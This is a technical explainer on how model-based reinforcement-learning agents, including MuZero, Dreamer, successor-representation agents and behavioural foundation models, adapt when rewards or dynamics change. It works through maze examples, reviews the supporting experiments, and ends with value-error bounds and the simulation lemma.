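Wan and colleagues compared three model-based methods in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. The methods used tables instead of neural networks, and each used its model to update the value of one state per step. The first method updated a randomly chosen state. The second updated the state the agent was in. The third also updated a randomly chosen state, but its model predicted two steps ahead instead of one.

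All three methods learned the first task about equally well. After the change, only the method with random updates and a one-step model switched to T2. The other two mostly moved back and forth between the goals and earned 0. They did worse than Sarsa(λ), which has no model and earned 1 by continuing to go to T1.

Suppose, for example, that a corridor of four squares, s1 to s4, runs from T2 to T1, and s4 is the zone that the agent can leave only by entering T1. With a discount factor of 0.97, the agent learns values of 3.65, 3.76, 3.88 and 4 for the four squares in the first phase. In the second phase it always starts at s4, so it lowers that square's value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

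In a test run from s3, moving towards T1 now looks worth 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 and moving away looks worth 0.97 × 3.76 = 3.65, so the agent moves away to s2. There, going back to s3 looks worth 3.76 and going on to s1 looks worth 3.54, so it goes back. It moves between s3 and s2 until the run times out. Every prediction in its model is correct, but its values are a mixture of old and new. Sarsa(λ) stores a value for each action, and its value for moving from s3 to s4 is still about 3.88, so it walks into the zone and collects the reward of 1.

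This is the half-updated behaviour described earlier. It happens because the agent updates values only in its current state, the first failure mode Wan and colleagues list.

Their second failure mode concerns the two-step model, which uses the present state and one action to predict where the agent will be two steps later. Its prediction therefore depends on what the agent usually does next. An agent that has learned the first task and steps from s2 to s1 will then head back towards T1, so the model learns that moving from s2 towards T2 leads back to s2. That was true under the old policy, but it hides the route to T2, and the agent can't correct it while confined to the zone around T1.

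A reward change can make a transition model stale even if the transition function T stays the same. This happens to a multi-step model that describes the agent's policy as well as the environment, because the policy now has to change. A one-step model isn't affected because it describes only the environment.

Van Seijen and colleagues gave otherwise similar agents models of different lengths and measured each agent's regret on the second task, with and without the earlier phases of training.

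| Steps the model predicts | Regret when learning from scratch | Regret after the earlier phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions helped the agent learn a single task but made it much worse at adapting. With a five-step model, the earlier training did not help.

Tabular agents can cope well with a reward change when they are free to move around. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) swapped two of the four rewards in a simulated grid. Their model-based agents, which used a learned model to rehearse imagined steps, all recovered within ten runs. Unlike the agents in LoCA, they could visit both changed sites.

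### MuZero's saved targets

MuZero, an agent that searches ahead with a learned model, reached state-of-the-art results in chess, Go and Atari games. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak cart has to get up a hill. With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Faster learning in general doesn't explain the difference, because with the same settings MuZero learned more slowly from scratch than Sarsa(λ). But MuZero's regret was still well above zero on a task much easier than the games it is known for.

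Wan and colleagues partly attribute this to the way MuZero learns values. It searches only a few steps ahead, five in the Atari games, and relies on stored values beyond that. It trains those values towards targets it computed when it visited each state and saved in its replay buffer. In the second phase of LoCA, the targets for states outside the T1 zone stay the same however often the agent replays them.

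*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes Reanalyse, a technique that reruns the search on stored states to compute new targets. This should help with the saved targets, but the buffer would still contain the old rewards.

### Too much old data, or too little

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn from camera images. Both compress the images into a latent state and learn to predict the next latent state and the reward. PlaNet uses these predictions to search for a good sequence of actions, while DreamerV2 uses them to train a policy and a critic on imagined runs. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets. As in the grid, the better target became the worse one, and the agent then saw only the area around that target.

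Neither agent adapted, with or without its old replay buffer. With the old buffer, DreamerV2 overestimated the reward at T1 because it was still training on data from before the change. In a later experiment with the same task, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) found that DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 when the true reward was 1.

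That error is enough to keep the agent at the wrong target, because T2 gives a reward of only 2 and T1 still looks better. If the reward predictor learns the average of the records it trains on, its estimate for T1 falls below 2 only when more than two thirds of the sampled records for T1 are new. This may be why the agents with old buffers also did badly in the third phase, when they could see the whole environment again. In that phase, neither agent exceeded 80 per cent of the best return under any setting that Wan and colleagues tried.

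The researchers also tried emptying the buffer when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 runs of random behaviour. DreamerV2 then learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to forget what they learned about situations that no longer appear in their training data, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

These are the third and fourth failure modes, and avoiding one tends to cause the other. A large buffer keeps stale records, but shrinking it discards some that are still correct. Relabelling the old rewards would avoid the problem, but only if someone told the agent the new reward function.

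The problem comes largely from how neural networks share what they learn between states. Wan and colleagues built a planner with a simpler kind of model, in which learning about one state affects the predictions for only a few others. It needed no buffer to train its model, adapted quickly on Mountain Car, and came close to the best return. A neural-network version of the same planner did not adapt this way, and when its model trained for longer in the second phase, it eventually forgot the reward at T2 completely.

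### Forgetting only the nearby records

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues modified the buffer to remove stale records and keep useful ones. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest records when it is full, but theirs drops the oldest record in the new record's neighbourhood once that neighbourhood holds enough records. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1, and the records about T2 stay. To determine which states are neighbours, the agent moves randomly at the start of training and trains a network to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

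With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler neural-network planner all adapted. In a small grid world, the simpler planner needed only about 25,600 records, while ordinary buffers failed even with 1.8 million. The two largest ordinary buffers brought the agent close to the best return for a while, when new records of T1 already outnumbered the old ones and records of other places remained. Performance fell once the records of other places disappeared too.

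The version for PlaNet and DreamerV2 uses the fact that the dynamics haven't changed. These agents train on whole sequences of steps, so removing single records would leave gaps. The method instead blanks out the old rewards and keeps the rest of the sequence, so the agent can still learn where actions lead without learning the old rewards.

After a dynamics change, the same method would keep the part of the record that had become wrong. The researchers tested only reward changes, but they note that if the dynamics also changed, the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours, since the distances between states could change.

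### Updating only the affected part

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) split the model into parts instead. Their agent groups states by the reward they give and trains a separate reward predictor for each group. In the LoCA tasks, it consistently formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When a reward doesn't fit its earlier experience, the agent clears the old records for the group where the reward occurred, then retrains that group's reward predictor while keeping the rest of the model frozen.

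This comes close to the ideal case, and the agents adapted much faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer. The version with separate reward predictors used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. An earlier version with a complete model for each group also worked but used three times as much of both.

Alver and colleagues also ran a variant in which the dynamics changed along with the reward. The zone around T1 became slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2, and all rewards became noisy. The results were similar, but they are weak evidence of how the agents would handle a dynamics change in general. An agent in the zone can't get out whether it slips or not, so the best goal from anywhere outside is still T2, and the agent can choose it without learning that the zone is slippery. The version with separate reward predictors can't learn this, because its transition model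 is frozen. Its change detector also responds to unusual rewards, so it would probably miss a dynamics change that left the reward in each state the same.

### Newer agents, mostly with changed dynamics

The LoCA studies used agents that are now several years old. More recent work has often used DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, and has mostly changed the dynamics.

In an early example, *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that makes the agent train more often on records that it has rarely replayed or that its model predicts badly. In one test, they restricted how far simulated bodies could move, then removed the restriction after 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 averaged a return of 508 with the method and 121 without it. The method also raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4 per cent in Crafter,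 a survival game in which each discovery opens up new possibilities.

Kauvar and colleagues say they haven't tailored the method to reward changes. In LoCA, it might even backfire. Once the model has learned that T1 gives a reward of 1, the old records showing a reward of 4 are among those it predicts worst, so the agent would tend to replay them more.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged body walk, then either doubled gravity or halved motor strength. The paper compares three agents after the change. The first continued training with its full replay buffer, the second relearned its dynamics model from scratch, and the third kept its model but dropped all but the newest 10,000 of about 150,000 records from its buffer. The table gives average returns over three runs.

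| Response to the change | Gravity, first 30,000 frames | Gravity, next 60,000 | Motors, first 30,000 frames | Motors, next 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 268 | 256 | 172 | 173 |
| Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 | 183 | 440 |
| Drop old records | 323 | 459 | 278 | 467 |

Dropping the old records worked best at first, though restarting the model did almost as well by the end. But when gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept everything recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that dropped its records levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid, so discarding it hurt performance. All the runs began from the same trained agent, so they don't show how much the result depends on the original training.

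Dropping old data helped here because gravity affects every step and the walker kept visiting the states it needed to learn about. It failed in LoCA because the agent was stuck in one corner and the records it lost were still correct. The difference between a dynamics change and a reward change therefore doesn't fully explain the two results.

Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, tested a close version of the ideal response to a dynamics change. They trained DreamerV3 in simulation to drive a rover, steer a spacecraft and fasten a bolt. Then they locked one of the rover's wheels, switched off three of the spacecraft's twelve thrusters and bent the screwdriver's mounting by 15 degrees. Without further rewards, the agents updated only the transition model, kept the old reward predictor, and trained a new policy on imagined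 runs.

Performance recovered quickly at first but stayed below that of an agent that still received rewards. It then became unstable and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the screwdriver. Orsula and colleagues think the latent state drifted from its original form. In DreamerV3, the transition model computes part of the latent state, and the reward predictor takes that state as input. Updating the transition model can therefore make a frozen reward predictor wrong, although the reward function hasn't changed. The reverse could also happen. DreamerV3 normally trains all these parts together, so retraining it on new rewards may alter the latent state on which its transition predictions depend.

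Other results give a rough idea of how long adaptation takes and where it fails. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3 to drive a small car. The agent needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real car, but only 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics. The study leaves reward changes to future work. In *Mars* (2024), a DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter earned an average reward of 11.5 in the original game, 5.3 in a version with altered terrain and 1.2 in a version that combined three kinds of rule changes.

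Reward changes also caused problems in *Adaptive World Models* (2024), which changed the target running speed of simulated bodies. A standard Dreamer agent struggled, while agents that also took the current task as an input adapted. This makes sense because the same movement earns a different reward when the target changes, so a reward predictor given only the movement can't fit both targets.

### When the new policy leads somewhere unfamiliar

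An agent that predicts the new reward perfectly may still plan badly, because its model may be wrong about parts of the environment that matter only under the new reward. Suppose the maze agent has nearly always gone to B, and its model wrongly predicts that C leads to an empty room. This error is harmless under the original rewards because B is the best choice anyway. If the rewards at X and Y then swap and the agent learns both new rewards, it calculates that B is worth 3.6 and C is worth 0, so it goes to B, although C is actually worth 9.

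The transition model's prediction for C was wrong from the start, so the model isn't stale. The reward change only made that error matter. The error makes C look worse than it is, so the agent stays away and may never correct it. An overestimate would have led the agent to C, where it would have discovered the error.

Such errors are likely in agents that have become good at a single task. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that late in training, most new experience comes from the best route, and the network's predictions for other places quickly get worse. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that a Dreamer agent must explore to keep its model from fitting only the dynamics along that route. An agent with good coverage of states and actions and a reasonably accurate reward model could in theory learn new behaviour without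 further interaction with the environment.

Agents in LoCA largely avoid this difficulty because they start from all over the environment in the first phase. The test would probably be harder for an agent that always started in the same place.

### Models that keep only what the old reward needed

Some agents don't predict everything about the next state. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* explains that MuZero trains its model to predict future rewards, values and actions. This training doesn't directly compare the predicted next state with the real one.

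The idea behind such models is value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it relative to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. Two transition models are value-equivalent if a Bellman update gives the same result with either of them, for every policy and value function in those sets. If the expected immediate rewards are the same, a learned model T̂ has to satisfy

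Σ T̂(s′|s,a) · V(s′) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

for each chosen V, averaged over the actions that the policy takes. The model can be wrong about where actions lead, as long as its errors cancel out in these sums. This lets a small model do the work of a much larger one.

A reward change can alter the value function so that the model's errors no longer cancel. Suppose the move "to B" in the maze leads to B only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise to another corridor, D, which ends in a separate room that also has a reward of 10. B and D are both worth 10, so a model that predicts B every time gives the correct value of 9 for the move. If the reward at the end of D falls to 0, the move is really worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, less than the 3.6 for going to C, but the model still gives 9. Correcting the reward predictor for D doesn't help, because the model never predicts that the agent will end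 up there.

In this example, the agent has to relearn part of its transition model even though the dynamics haven't changed. Its model was accurate enough for the old reward but had merged two places that differ under the new reward.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in these terms, but a trained MuZero may not even reach value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that its model predicted values poorly for unfamiliar policies, which an agent has to evaluate when its reward changes. Even for the policy MuZero was already following, the errors grew quickly as the model predicted more steps ahead. The study suggests, but does not test, that models trained to reconstruct what the agent observes, as Dreamer's are, might generalise better when data are scarce because they learn from a richer signal.

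## What happens to an agent that stores predictions of future states?

An agent can store predictions of which states it will visit separately from its predictions of reward. After most reward changes, it has to relearn only the rewards and can then act well immediately. After a dynamics change, its stored predictions of visits are wrong, and it corrects them about as slowly as a model-free agent corrects its values.

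### The successor representation

The best-known table of this kind is the successor representation, M, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of the idea in AI and neuroscience, define the entry M(s,s′) as the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits discounted:

M(s,s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ]

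The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the term 1(…) equals 1 if the agent arrives at s′ on that step and 0 otherwise. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward for entering that state, then adds the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) · R(s′)

This takes far less computation than planning, because the agent has already added up the steps.

Suppose the maze agent keeps one row for each move. In the original maze, its row for going from A to B has 1 for B, 0.9 for X and 0 for everything else. Its row for going to C has 1 for C and 0.9 for Y. The moves to B and C are therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

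Someone then swaps the rewards and places the agent at B and C a few times, but never at A. The agent learns that X gives 4 and Y gives 10. Its table is still correct, so the 0.9 entry for X now gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the entry for Y gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. Back at A, the agent goes to C on its first attempt.

If the destinations swap instead, the agent learns at B and C that B now leads to Y and C to X, and it corrects its rows for those two states. But its row for going from A to B still has 0.9 for X, so it values that move at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent goes to B and collects 4. Its stored predictions now contradict each other, because it correctly expects 4 when it is at B but still values going there at 9.

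Carvalho and colleagues also write the whole table as a sum:

M = Tπ + γ(Tπ)² + γ²(Tπ)³ + …

Here Tπ holds the one-step probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy π. A single altered transition can change the row for every state from which the agent might reach it, whereas a one-step transition model would need only one correction.

The agent can repair its table much as Q-learning repairs values. After each move, it shifts the row towards a 1 in the new state's column plus γ times the new state's own row. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trip from A to B after the destination swap lowers the entry for X to 0.45 and raises the entry for Y to 0.45. Going to B is then worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.3, the same value the Q-learning agent reached after one such trip. If the agent never explores, it gets stuck just as the Q-learning agent did.

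Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, propose two remedies. The agent can do extra computation to update the table when it has to choose, or it can replay remembered steps between choices. In the maze, the memory that "to B" leads from A to B is still correct after the destinations swap. Replaying this memory and the matching one for C twice each brings the value of "to B" to 4.95 and the value of "to C" to 7.65. The agent would then choose C without having returned to A since the change.

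### When a new reward changes the route

*Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals pursue several kinds of reward, points out that an agent with M can recompute its values instantly after any change to the rewards. M depends on the policy as well as the dynamics, so the recomputed values are correct for the policy M describes. But a reward change may mean the agent should now act differently further along its route.

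Suppose C has a second exit, to a room Z that gives a reward of 1. The agent prefers Y, so its row for going from A to C has 0.9 for Y and 0 for Z. The reward at Z then rises to 20, and the agent discovers this when someone places it at C. Going to C is now worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, but the old row gives 0.9 × 4 + 0 × 20 = 3.6. So the agent goes from A to B, although it would go to Z if it were already at C. The multi-step models in the LoCA experiments became stale for the same reason.

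How much this matters depends on the policy the agent followed while building the table. If it had chosen at random between Y and Z, both entries would be 0.45. After the change, the agent would value going to C at 0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 20 = 10.8. This is well below the true value of 18 but above the 9 for B, so the agent would make the right first move.

The table below gives the values of going from A to B and from A to C when the agent has revisited only B and C since the change. The successor agent's stored predictions assume the policy that was best before the change.

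| Change | True values | Q-learning | Successor representation | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments at X and Y swap | 3.6 and 9 | 9 and 3.6 | 3.6 and 9 | 3.6 and 9 |
| Destinations swap | 3.6 and 9 | 9 and 3.6 | 9 and 3.6 | 3.6 and 9 |
| Payment at Z rises to 20 | 9 and 18 | 9 and 3.6 | 9 and 3.6 | 9 and 18 |

### Do people store such predictions?

Momennejad and colleagues used these differences to study how people make decisions. Their first experiment used the two three-stimulus sequences described earlier and swapped either the final rewards or the final stimuli. They analysed data from 58 participants, who each played twenty games: eight with a reward swap, eight with a transition swap and four with no change. Participants rated their preference between the two opening stimuli before and after the change, and the researchers measured how far the rating moved towards the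 stimulus that was now better.

People adjusted after both kinds of swap, but more after reward swaps (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Their ratings hardly moved when nothing had changed, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The gap between the two swaps was fairly small, about 0.4 standard deviations of the difference across participants. Compared with games without a change, people adjusted by about 1.3 standard deviations after reward swaps and 1.2 after transition swaps.

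An agent with only stored values would not adjust after either swap, since it never revisits the opening stimuli. A full planner would adjust equally after both swaps, and so would an agent that mixes planning with stored values. A successor representation would produce the difference that the researchers found.

But people might instead plan with an ordinary model and be worse at learning changed transitions than changed rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, participants met the learning criterion about as quickly after a transition swap as after a reward swap, which is some evidence against this explanation.

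Their second experiment tested the alternative more directly. They recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had failed to learn the best choices in at least one game, leaving 88. Participants moved through a castle. From the entrance they chose one of two middle rooms, and from there a door to one of three treasure rooms. At first, they could reach the largest treasure through only one of the middle rooms.

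Each participant played four games. In three of them, a change made the other middle room the better choice:

- The reward change raised the treasure that participants would already have chosen from that room.
- The "policy revaluation" raised the smallest treasure so much that participants should now use a different door from that room.
- The transition change altered the available doors, so that the largest treasure could be reached only through that room.

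In the fourth game, the largest treasure grew larger, so the best route stayed the same. Participants had nine trials, none starting at the entrance, to learn about each change. They then made a single choice from the entrance, and the researchers recorded whether they switched rooms.

The odds of switching were about twice as high after the reward change as after either the policy or the transition change. Momennejad and colleagues found no significant difference between the policy and transition changes (p = 0.58).

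The policy condition changed only a reward, and participants learned about it as they did in the reward condition, from trials that began in the treasure rooms. If people were planners who learned transitions poorly, they should have done as well after the policy change as after the reward change. They did worse, so poor transition learning can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out every kind of planning, because a planner that saves effort by ignoring doors that used to be bad could also miss the new treasure. Each person also made only one choice per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the policy and transition changes.

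A successor representation alone doesn't fit the data either. It predicts no adjustment after the policy and transition changes, but people switched far more often than in the control game. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid that averages the values from a successor representation and model-based planning. In the first experiment, people also took longer to answer after transition swaps than after reward swaps, as they might if they planned more when their stored predictions were out of date.

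The hybrid matched the results closely, but it had two adjustable parameters where each pure model had one, and the researchers fitted it to only a few averages. The stronger argument for the hybrid is that neither pure model can produce the pattern at all. Replay could also produce it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which of these versions is right.

It is also unclear how people learn such predictions. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, note that researchers have often assumed one-step updates like those in the maze but have rarely compared them with alternatives. One alternative is to spread each update over several earlier states, as Sarsa(λ) does.

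### Features in place of states

A successor table needs an entry for every pair of states, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. Successor features replace the states with a short list of numbers, φ(s), that describes each state. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, φ(s)·w. The agent stores ψ(s,a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in state s, and then calculates

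Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

A new reward requires only new weights w if it is still a weighted sum of the same features. Suppose a warehouse robot's features count delivered parcels and collisions. If its owners double the penalty for collisions, one weight changes and the stored totals remain correct for the robot's present policy. But if they begin to care about noise, no choice of weights can express the new reward, because none of the features measures noise.

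The stored totals still depend on the policy. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, generalised policy improvement, in which the agent stores successor features for several policies and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. In the maze with the extra room, a second stored policy that goes from C to Z would have an entry of 0.9 for Z. When the reward at Z rises to 20, this policy gives the correct value of 18 for going to C. The remedy helps only if the agent has already stored a policy that does well under the new reward.

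### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations extend this from a few policies to a continuous family. Each policy has a code z, a list of numbers. A forward network F takes the current state s, an action a and z, and a backward network B takes a possible future state s′. The dot product of their outputs, F(s,a,z)·B(s′), estimates how often policy z will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.

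To pursue a new reward, the agent multiplies B(s) by the reward at s for many recorded states and averages the results to get z, the code for the new task. The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

This largely solves the problem of the extra room. Given the new code, F predicts the visits of a policy suited to the new reward, whereas the successor table could predict only the old policy's visits. The solution is approximate because the networks have limited capacity and the new reward may be unlike any reward the codes can express.

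Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as solving any task in an environment after pretraining, with no additional training or planning. A behavioural foundation model is an agent with this ability. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* makes a condition explicit by defining such a model "for a fixed MDP". Since the reward may vary, this means the dynamics must stay fixed.

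The agent still needs information about the new reward. The usual method needs a large set of recorded states labelled with that reward (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). A newer method, OptiBFM, lets the agent work out the task from rewards it collects as it acts.

The approach has moved beyond small mazes. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trained a humanoid controller on recordings of human motion and simulated experience without task rewards. The same model can then copy a movement or maximise a new reward. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the development from successor features through forward-backward representations to TD-JEPA, which learns by predicting its own internal descriptions of future states. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* studies a simpler method that predicts the next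 internal description from the current one and the actions taken. These predictions don't depend on a policy, but without a safeguard the descriptions can collapse, and the agent then does badly on new tasks.

### Why training on several dynamics can fail

In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that training in many environments does not teach an agent with standard forward-backward representations to handle dynamics changes, even in the environments it trained in.

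Suppose half of an agent's experience comes from the original maze and half from the maze with swapped destinations, and nothing tells the agent which is which. Going to B then leads to X half the time and to Y half the time, and so does going to C. The best-fitting entries in both rows average these two outcomes, giving 0.45 for X and 0.45 for Y, even though each move leads to only one of them in any given maze. Under the original rewards, both moves look worth 6.3, although in each maze one is worth 9 and the other 3.6. The two moves will tie whatever the rewards at X and Y are.

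Bobrin and colleagues show the same effect in a grid where the walls and doors move between episodes. When they trained a model on a single layout, most of its policy codes gave the same best action from a given position. Training on a mix of layouts made the codes give different actions, and the resulting policy performed poorly in every layout.

They also derive a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. The limit includes the model's worst prediction error across its training environments, which can't shrink as they add environments. A looser limit doesn't prove that the agent gets worse, since the agent can still perform well and more environments may also bring more data.

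The proposed fix lets the agent work out which dynamics it is facing. A network takes a short record of states, actions and next states, without rewards, and summarises the dynamics in a vector h. The forward network receives h along with the policy code, but the backward network does not receive h because including it there made the results worse. At test time, the agent computes h from one run of random exploration.

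This version is called Belief-FB. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws policy codes from around h during training instead of uniformly. Different dynamics then use different parts of the space of codes and interfere less with one another.

Bobrin and colleagues tested the agents on dynamics absent from their training: rooms with moved doors, mazes with new walls, a simulated four-legged "ant" in wind from a new direction, and object handling with lower friction. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. HILP, a competing method, learns how many steps apart states are.

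| Method | Rooms | Mazes | Ant in wind | Low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
| Forward-backward with environment label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The paper's headline claim is a gain of up to twofold. In these results, Rotation-FB scored between about 1.4 and 3 times as much as the best rival method, depending on the task. (In the friction test, the best rival was an earlier way of giving the model context, with a score of 0.40.)

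In familiar environments, the label identified the agent's environment exactly, and the agent scored 0.90 in the rooms and 780 with the ant. Its scores collapsed in new environments, where the label gave it no information. The vector h is useful because it summarizes the dynamics and so can carry over to new environments. For the ant, the vectors formed a circle that matched the wind's direction, including the four directions left out of training.

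The repair did poorly when the exploratory record was shorter than a full episode of 100 steps, and random exploration may reveal too little in larger environments. Bobrin and colleagues also tested only a few kinds of dynamics change. Because h is also a stored quantity, if the wind turns after the agent has computed it, the agent needs a new record before it can act on the new conditions.

### Later results with changing dynamics

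Grigsby and colleagues found the same failure in a different test. They used a grid of coloured cells, each with its own reward, that can be rearranged so that any two cells may become neighbours. The agent gets six episodes to find the best cell and stay there. Behavioural foundation models adapt to new rewards when the arrangement is fixed, but "immediately collapse" when trained on several arrangements.

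Their repair also estimates the dynamics from recent experience, but it updates the estimate at every step. They train a network to infer which action the agent took between two states and to predict an internal description of the next state. Both tasks are easier if the network has identified the current dynamics. The foundation model then treats the estimate as part of the state, so its learning method can stay the same. This restored adaptation in the grid, and performance on unfamiliar tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew.

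They also trained models to make a simulated humanoid copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. The figures below are average errors in joint position, so lower is better.

| Training | Familiar dynamics | Unfamiliar dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied, without an estimate of the dynamics | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with an estimate of the dynamics | 121.5 | 145.9 |

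Grigsby and colleagues treat the model trained without variation as the best case for familiar dynamics. Varied training raised the error under those dynamics, and adding the estimate of the dynamics removed about 70 per cent of the increase. Under unfamiliar dynamics, varied training cut the error by about 22 per cent without the estimate, and adding the estimate cut it by only another 4 per cent. Averaging was therefore much less harmful than in the mazes, probably because a humanoid needs similar movements in slightly different winds, whereas two mazes may require opposite turns.

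Grigsby and colleagues then combined their method with meta-learning across many tasks. In their grid, ordinary meta-learning needed both varied environments and varied reward functions to do well on new tasks. The combined agent, MetaBFM, could match ordinary meta-learning on tasks like those in training and also generalise to reward functions outside the training set. They suggest that developers could therefore put less effort into specifying additional training rewards and more into designing varied environments.

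## Is an error about the dynamics more costly than an error about the reward?

In the worst case, a small error about where actions lead can hurt an agent's performance much more than a reward error of the same numerical size when the agent looks far ahead. The difference shrinks as the horizon gets shorter, and it disappears in the example maze.

### The value error from each change

Take an agent with a fixed policy. Let r list the expected reward in each state under that policy, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The Bellman equation is then V = r + γPV, and solving it gives

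V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which gives the discounted number of visits to each state. It is the successor representation again, except that it also counts the starting state.

If the rewards change to r′ and the dynamics stay the same, the visits stay the same too, and the value error is

V′ − V = (I − γP)⁻¹ (r′ − r)

This is linear in the change. Doubling the reward change doubles the error, and the errors from two separate reward changes add up.

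Suppose instead that P changes to P′ and r stays the same. Subtracting the old Bellman equation from the new one gives

V′ − V = γP′V′ − γPV = γP′(V′ − V) + γ(P′ − P)V

and collecting the terms in V′ − V gives

V′ − V = γ(I − γP′)⁻¹ (P′ − P)V

The last factor, (P′ − P)V, is the change in the average old value of the next state. The rest of the formula adds up that change over all the visits the agent makes under the new dynamics. If an action now leads to a different room with the same old value, the error is zero.

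The error isn't linear in the change, because P′ also appears inside the inverse. In the earlier example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent stays there with probability p. At γ = 0.9, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 1.26 to the state's value, while raising it twice as far, from 0.5 to 1, adds 8.18, about 6.5 times as much.

In the maze, the two formulas give the same error. Suppose the agent receives its reward for being at X or Y, so B is worth 9 at first. Swapping the rewards lowers the reward at X by 6, which lowers the value of B by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Swapping the destinations replaces a next state worth 10 with one worth 4, which lowers the value of B by the same amount. The errors match because the run ends at X or Y, so each destination's value is a single reward. In a longer task, the values of two destinations can differ by many steps' worth of reward.

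If both r and P change, the error is

V′ − V = (I − γP′)⁻¹ [ (r′ − r) + γ(P′ − P)V ]

This version is also necessary when the reward depends on the state the agent enters, because a dynamics change then alters r as well. In the maze with rewards for arrival, the r′ − r term accounts for the whole error from the destination swap.

### The simulation lemma

Both formulas limit the error if every reward lies between 0 and 1. For an error about the reward, the limit is ε/(1−γ), the largest reward error times the effective horizon. This is the same as the earlier limit for the best policy's values.

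Now suppose the transition probabilities are wrong by at most δ in total variation, which means that at most a share δ of the probability goes to the wrong next states. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this can change the average value of the next state by at most δ/(1−γ). The agent may meet such an error at every step, which brings in the effective horizon a second time. Together, the two limits are

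value error ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. It applies whether a model is stale or was never accurate.

At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100. A reward error of 0.01 at every step changes a policy's value by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. A transition error of 0.01 changes it by at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 99. That bound is almost useless, because no policy can have a value above 100. At a transition error of 0.02, the bound is 198, which is larger than any possible change.

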